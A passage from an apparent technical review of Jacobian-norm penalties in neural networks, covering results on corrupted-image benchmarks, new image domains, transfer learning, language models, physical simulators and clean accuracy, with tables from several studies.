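CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C add corruptions such as noise, blur, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression to the usual test sets, at five levels of severity. They are a natural test of the penalty on realistic changes, but published results for the full Jacobian penalty are hard to find. The closest result is Martnishn and Anderson's average gain of 2.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which they got by combining a layer-by-layer penalty with new activation functions. Martnishn left CIFAR-10-C out of the later study because its 960 training runs would have taken too much compute with convolutional networks.

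On CIFAR-10-C, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that training on Gaussian noise beat adversarial training overall, but both methods made accuracy considerably worse on severe fog and low contrast. A likely reason is that these corruptions shrink the differences between images, and that networks trained with either method have learned to ignore small differences. Cutting the contrast to a tenth, for example, cuts the distance between any two images to a tenth. The Jacobian penalty also makes networks less sensitive to small differences, so it could have the same weakness.

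Earlier papers had found that training with noise helps very little or not at all against corruptions that are not noise. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reached the opposite conclusion after fine-tuning an ImageNet classifier with different noise levels. With a well-chosen σ, Gaussian noise also helped against the other corruptions in ImageNet-C. A single σ was enough, and drawing σ from a range made the network less robust to these corruptions.

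Wiemann and colleagues got further gains in 2026 by alternating between clean and noisy epochs. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, adding noise in one epoch in every five. Accuracy improved on clean images, on the corruption benchmarks and on ImageNet-R, which contains altered versions of 200 ImageNet classes. The convolutional networks gained more from impulse noise and the transformer more from Gaussian noise. Wiemann and colleagues compared their method with four others, including AugMix, which combines several alterations of each image, but did not compare it with an explicit Jacobian penalty.

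These gains do not necessarily carry over to the penalty. The Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has standard deviations from 0.08 to 0.38, and the 2019 paper used training noise with σ as high as 0.4. Training with noise this strong changes the network's behavior far from the clean images, where the penalty has no direct effect. A useful experiment would train the same network with each method, match them on clean accuracy and report results for each type of corruption separately.

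### New sources of images

Evidence on new image sources is more direct, although it concerns variants of the penalty. In *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021) trained a network on images from several sources and tested it on a source left out of training. They penalized the unsquared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the feature extractor, the part of the network before the final layers. They computed this penalty at random mixtures, each combining one image from every training source, to make the features smooth between the sources as well.

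The datasets were ColorMNIST, which has colored digits, and two collections of everyday objects, PACS (photos, art, cartoons and sketches) and Office-Home (art, clip art, product pictures and photos). The table gives per-class accuracy, averaged over the choice of test source. Conditional alignment trains the features so that a second network can't predict which source an image of a given class came from.

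| Dataset | Ordinary training | With penalty | Conditional alignment | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 50.9% | 54.5% | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| PACS | 77.7% | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.3% |
| Office-Home | 54.7% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 59.1% |

The penalty also improved both of the other training methods that Shui and colleagues tried, with average gains of 1.2 to 6.2 points. They used only images from the training sources to choose the penalty weight, which was between 0.00001 and 1 for the object datasets. On PACS, accuracy first rose and then fell as the weight increased.

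The Jacobian penalty helped only slightly on the hardest ColorMNIST test. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, and the digit's color agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the images in this test. Accuracy was 26.8% with ordinary training and 29.1% with the penalty, while random guessing would give 50%. The penalized network still relied mostly on color. This is unsurprising, because color predicts the label in the training data, so the classification loss keeps the network sensitive to it.

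Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, compared classifiers trained with a Jacobian penalty to classifiers trained with Gaussian noise. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and retrained only its last layer on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, then did the same with ImageNet followed by CIFAR-10. Like Shui and colleagues, they penalized the feature extractor's Jacobian, but they used Hoffman and colleagues' method and the squared norm.

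Xu and colleagues define relative transfer as accuracy on the new dataset minus accuracy on the old one, compared with the same difference for ordinary training. A stronger penalty and stronger noise both raised this score, but it can rise even when the network gets worse on both datasets. If accuracy falls from 95% to 85% on the old dataset and from 50% to 45% on the new one, relative transfer improves by 5 points. Xu and colleagues observed that a strong penalty reduced both performance on the original dataset and robustness to PGD attacks. They also report that basic regularization improved absolute accuracy on the new dataset in some cases.

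In their experiments, relative transfer and robustness to attacks were also negatively correlated, at about −0.9. When they forced the last layer's weights to be large, the feature extractor became less sensitive and relative transfer rose, but the whole network became easier to attack. A penalty on the features alone leaves the last layer free to amplify them, so its results on new datasets may not hold for the penalty on logits.

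### Text, heartbeats and physical systems

Text has no small perturbations in the ordinary sense because words are discrete. In *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jukić and Šnajder (2024) therefore differentiate with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent words or word pieces inside a language model. Their method, JacHess, uses random projections to penalize the Jacobian and second derivatives of every layer's output. They tested it on models of up to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA-2.

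JacHess improved accuracy on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and brought the models' predicted probabilities closer to their actual accuracy. It outperformed ordinary fine-tuning and other Jacobian-based methods. Jukić and Šnajder also examined robustness to noise in the embeddings and to corrupted words. Only the embedding noise resembles the noise in the identity, because replacing a word moves its embedding all the way to another word's. JacHess also penalizes second derivatives, so the gains can't be credited to the Jacobian penalty alone.

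Martnishn's heartbeat recordings are a harsher test because the added Gaussian noise had ten times the power of the signal. No regularizer was consistently best. Spectral normalization did best with two of the four activation functions, the layer-by-layer penalty with one, and a penalty on the loss gradient with the fourth.

A network that simulates a physical system takes its own output as input at every step, so the perturbations it faces are its own errors. Janvier and Meunier trained such networks on short trajectories and tested them on ones five to eight times longer. They estimated the squared Frobenius norm with ten random vectors and tuned λ on held-out data. The penalty made long simulations of the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos, more stable, though other methods did better. It was the worst method they tested on a rotating rigid body.

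They attribute the poor result to the difficulty of choosing λ from short trajectories, on which a network that will later diverge can still look accurate. Also, a classifier should ignore most changes to its input, whereas an accurate simulator has to amplify some differences between states by as much as the physical system does. Janvier and Meunier had more success with a penalty on differences between the network's Jacobian and the true system's along the direction of motion.

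## Experiments on clean accuracy

The Jacobian penalty can raise or lower accuracy on unaltered test images. Hoffman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using the same penalty weight for different training set sizes. With 30 training images per class, the penalty raised accuracy from 26.6% to 30.0%. With all 50,000 training images, it lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. A likely reason is that a small training set can be fit in many ways, and the flatter fits tend to generalize better. A large training set already rules out most of the bad fits, so the penalty mainly removes detail that the network could have used.

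### Small training sets

Varga and colleagues compared several regularizers on random sets of 2,000 images, again with ten runs each. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a residual network with about 2.5 million parameters for CIFAR-10. The baselines already had weight decay.

| Added regularizer | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.39% | 55.63% |
| Jacobian penalty, one projection | 97.79% | 59.24% |
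| Loss-gradient penalty | 97.89% | 57.45% |
| Confidence penalty | 97.57% | 58.30% |

The spread between runs gives a 95% confidence interval for the Jacobian penalty's accuracy gain of about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on MNIST and 1.9 to 5.3 points on CIFAR-10. The confidence penalty, which discourages probabilities close to 0 or 1, takes much less computation because it needs no gradient with respect to the input. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was within 0.9 points of the Jacobian penalty's, a difference well within the noise.

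The Jacobian penalty's benefit partly overlaps with that of older regularizers. On 2,000 digits, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.44 points without weight decay and 0.33 points with weight decay. In a separate comparison, it raised accuracy by 0.60 points for a plain network and 0.36 points for one with dropout.

Varga and colleagues trained on 2,000 labeled MNIST digits but used another 10,000 to choose the penalty weight. Someone with only 2,000 labels would have much less data for choosing it. In these experiments, accuracy was fairly insensitive to the weight, so a poorer choice may do little harm.

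Hoffman and colleagues trained on as few as one image per class, with 15 runs per setting. On MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.1 points with one image per class, 1.2 with three, 1.2 with ten and 0.9 with 30. They call none of these differences significant, although their intervals for 30 images per class imply a gain of roughly 0.3 to 1.5 points. Weight decay did about as well on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the penalty's gain rose from 2.0 points with one image per class to 3.4 with 30. Dropout did better with 30 images per class, reaching 31.4% accuracy. Combining the penalty, weight decay and dropout gave the highest accuracy at all of these sizes on both datasets, including 33.4% with 30 CIFAR-10 images per class.

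### How the gain changes with more data

Sokolić and colleagues ran the widest set of accuracy experiments, penalizing the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities. They computed the full Jacobian for their fully connected and ordinary convolutional networks, which increased the time for a training step on MNIST from 0.003 to 0.030 seconds.

The experiments on residual networks used a layer-by-layer form of the penalty. At each layer, it draws one class at random and penalizes the squared gradient of the network's output for that class with respect to the layer's input, treating that input as fixed. Gu and Rigazio's version uses the layer's own output instead. On ImageNet, the form used in these experiments lengthened a training step by 58%.

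The table gives test accuracy first without the penalty and then with it, for the smallest and largest training sets in each experiment. In the MNIST and LaRED rows, the network without the penalty used weight decay instead. LaRED contains depth images of ten people making 81 hand gestures, and the training images come from six of those people.

| Task | Form of penalty | Least data | Most data |
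|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Full | 1,000 images: 94.00%, 96.03% | 50,000 images: 99.10%, 99.35% |
| LaRED, same people | Full | 2,000 images: 61.40%, 63.56% | 50,000 images: 97.18%, 97.54% |
| LaRED, new people | Full | 2,000 images: 31.53%, 32.62% | 50,000 images: 45.12%, 46.78% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Full | 2,500 images: 60.86%, 66.15% | 50,000 images: 87.44%, 88.95% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Layer by layer | 2,500 images: 55.69%, 62.79% | 50,000 images, augmented: 93.34%, 94.32% |
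| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Layer by layer | Not augmented: 28.29%, 35.69% | Augmented: 46.75%, 47.51% |

The penalty helped in every row, and the gain shrank as the data grew in all but one. In that row, LaRED with new people, the gain rose from 1.1 to 1.7 points. More images of the same six people add little information about how a seventh person's hand looks, so the training set stayed small in this sense.

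On ImageNet, Sokolić and colleagues varied the amount of training data by augmentation, training on randomly cropped and recolored copies of the images. Without augmentation, the network reached 89.8% accuracy on its training images and only 28.3% on test images. The penalty cut that gap from 61.5 points to 23.8, mostly by lowering training accuracy to 59.5%. Augmentation alone cut the gap to 13.1 points and raised test accuracy by 18.5 points. Adding the penalty then raised test accuracy by less than one more point.

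On MNIST, a four-layer fully connected network trained on 20,000 images with the Jacobian penalty was about as accurate as one trained on 50,000 images with weight decay.

### Full training sets

Hoffman and colleagues report accuracy and the norm of J on test images for networks trained on all the training data. They give 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

| Regularizer | MNIST accuracy | MNIST ‖J‖_F | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ‖J‖_F |
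|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 ± 0.1% | 32.9 | 76.8 ± 0.4% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2 ± 0.1% | 4.6 | 77.8 ± 0.2% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6 ± 0.1% | 21.5 | 80.7 ± 0.4% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0 ± 0.0% | 1.1 | 75.4 ± 0.2% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1 ± 0.1% | 1.2 | 78.6 ± 0.2% | 5.2 |

On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty cut the norm by a factor of 30 without a significant change in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it cut the norm by a factor of 29 and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points (0.9 to 1.9 given the intervals). Training with all three regularizers gave an accuracy 2.1 points lower than training with dropout alone. The Jacobian penalty is the more likely cause, since weight decay on its own raised accuracy, but this is unconfirmed because no run combined only weight decay and dropout. Hoffman and colleagues used the MNIST penalty weight on CIFAR-10, so a smaller weight might have lowered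 accuracy less.

On CIFAR-10, dropout gave both the highest accuracy and the largest Jacobian norm, 46 times that of the network trained with the Jacobian penalty. A small Jacobian is therefore not a reliable sign of good generalization.

Varga and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a stronger network and standard augmentation. Accuracy was 93.71% without the penalty and stayed between 93.54% and 93.74% for weights up to 0.003. At the three largest weights, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, it was 93.01%, 92.49% and 93.14%. These are single runs, and the rise at 0.1 suggests that chance accounts for differences of about half a point. The loss-gradient penalty did better, with accuracy above the baseline at six of seven weights and a maximum of 94.14%.

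These accuracy losses conflict with the gains of 1.0 and 1.5 points that Sokolić and colleagues measured on all of CIFAR-10, possibly because a penalty on logits, unlike one on probabilities or on the loss gradient, does not fade as the network becomes confident. But the networks and training procedures also differ, and neither group compared penalties on logits and probabilities on the full dataset.

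A more recent test by Tsyganov and colleagues found no clear effect in either direction. They trained their CIFAR-100 networks for 200 epochs with weight decay, using randomly flipped and cropped images. Accuracy with the Frobenius penalty was 0.2 points above the 75.5% baseline, a difference smaller than the variation between the three runs. Penalties on the spectral and infinity norms did about equally well.

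### Accuracy as the penalty weight varies

Jakubovitz and Giryes varied the weight of their unsquared penalty over the widest range.

| λ | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.08% | 88.79% |
| 0.001 | 99.00% | 88.69% |
| 0.01 | 98.97% | 88.76% |
| 0.05 | 98.62% | 88.73% |
| 0.1 | 98.44% | 89.16% |
| 0.5 | 96.92% | 89.16% |
| 1 | 95.24% | 87.82% |
| 2 | not tested | 86.30% |
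| 5 | not tested | 81.46% |

On MNIST, accuracy declined slowly up to λ = 0.1 and faster after that. On CIFAR-10, it stayed within half a point of the baseline up to λ = 0.5. The small rise at 0.1 and 0.5 is 37 of 10,000 test images, about what chance would produce. The fall at large λ is expected if, as Walker and colleagues argue, a network with J = 0 can no longer tell examples apart.

Beyond a certain weight, stronger regularization lowers accuracy without improving robustness. The average distance DeepFool needed to change a prediction was greatest at λ = 0.1 on MNIST and at λ = 2 on CIFAR-10. Raising λ to 1 on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by a further 3.2 and 4.8 points, respectively, and slightly reduced the distance.

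Hoffman and colleagues plotted accuracy against perturbation size for several values of λ, using one network on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10. Larger values generally made accuracy fall more slowly as the perturbation grew, but lowered clean accuracy by varying amounts. The researchers base their claim that the penalty can typically double the fooling distance with little loss of clean accuracy on these plots. Jakubovitz and Giryes's results fit this claim on CIFAR-10, where λ = 0.05 doubled the DeepFool distance and lowered clean accuracy by 0.06 points, but not on MNIST, where no value of λ increased the distance by more than 66%.

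On ImageNet, Hoffman and colleagues used regularization weights at most a tenth as large. They trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on randomly cropped and flipped images, with weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate divided by 10 every 30 epochs. They plotted the results but did not tabulate clean accuracy, and with only one run per regularization weight, a small drop in accuracy would be hard to distinguish from chance.

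Doubling a short distance is a modest goal for robustness. Noack and colleagues used heavier penalties to get larger gains, and these lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 10 and 16 points.

### Penalizing from the start or afterwards

Adding the penalty only after ordinary training, as Jakubovitz and Giryes did, may limit the loss of clean accuracy. On MNIST, this gave 98.44% accuracy, against 98.35% with the penalty from the start and 99.08% with no penalty. The late penalty also gave slightly better robustness.

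They reason that the first phase trains the network for accuracy alone, and the second then changes an already good solution only a little. The two schedules differ by just nine test images, but the difference is more believable because the loss-gradient and Cross-Lipschitz penalties also gave higher accuracy when added late, by 0.19 and 0.27 points, and because Jakubovitz and Giryes report similar results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

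Accuracy rose from 99.08% to 99.44% after a second training phase with the loss-gradient penalty, but some of that gain could come from the additional updates. The reported results do not include a control network that continued ordinary training for the same time, which would settle this. The late penalty has a clearer practical advantage, because it works on a network that has already been trained and adds computation only in the second phase.

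### Between the training points

A penalty at the training points would be unlikely to improve accuracy on new inputs if it flattened the function only at those points. Varga and colleagues tested this on a problem simple enough to plot. They sampled 100 points from the curve sin(5x) for x between −1 and 1, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the values, and fitted a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 64 units. They measured the squared error against the true curve at 900 evenly spaced points.

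As the penalty weight λ rose, the fitted curve became smoother everywhere, including between the training points. The error was lowest at λ = 0.03, where it was about a tenth of the unpenalized network's error. At λ = 0.001, the penalty raised the error by about half. Too large a penalty flattened the curve, and at λ = 10 the error was 120 times that of the unpenalized network.

Varga and colleagues checked whether the network could fit a staircase function, which is flat at each training point and steep in between. They added a second point 0.001 to the right of each training point, with the same value. The network fitted these pairs, so it could have learned a staircase in the original test, but it did not.

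In one dimension, there is little room for a staircase function that is flat at the training points and steep between them, because the 100 training points are on average only 0.02 apart. Digit images have 784 dimensions and lie much farther apart. The improvements in test accuracy on small image datasets are therefore better evidence that the penalty has an effect beyond the training points.

The absolute errors in the sine test also look too small. Even if the true curve were a constant, averaging 100 values with noise of 0.1 would leave an expected squared error of 0.0001, but the lowest error in the paper is 0.000016. Either the noise or the scale of the errors probably differs from the description, so only the ratios between the errors are informative.

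### Weak baselines

These four groups' networks reached between 76.8% and 93.7% accuracy when trained on all of CIFAR-10 without the penalty. Noack and colleagues' ordinary network reached 95.0% in 2019, and vision transformers pretrained on larger image collections now exceed 99%. On ImageNet, the augmented baseline of Sokolić and colleagues reached only 46.75%, partly because they used crops of 112 by 112 pixels. A standard ResNet-18 reaches about 70% on 224-pixel crops.

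Almost any regularizer can improve a weak baseline. The clearest example is ImageNet, where the penalty's gain fell from 7.4 points to 0.8 once the network was trained with ordinary augmentation. The gains on small training sets may also shrink with a stronger baseline, since most of those networks started from random weights and were trained without augmentation. Today, someone with 2,000 labeled photographs would usually fine-tune a pretrained network, and none of the experiments in this section tests the penalty in that setting. The nearest evidence is from language models, where JacHess improved fine-tuning, but JacHess also penalizes second derivatives.

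The penalty may also reduce clean accuracy more on strong networks than on these. A network at 77% accuracy makes many errors unrelated to fine detail, while one at 99% may rely on small differences between images, which the penalty makes it less sensitive to. Measuring this would require a current pretrained network, several runs per penalty weight, and a baseline tuned as carefully as the penalized version.
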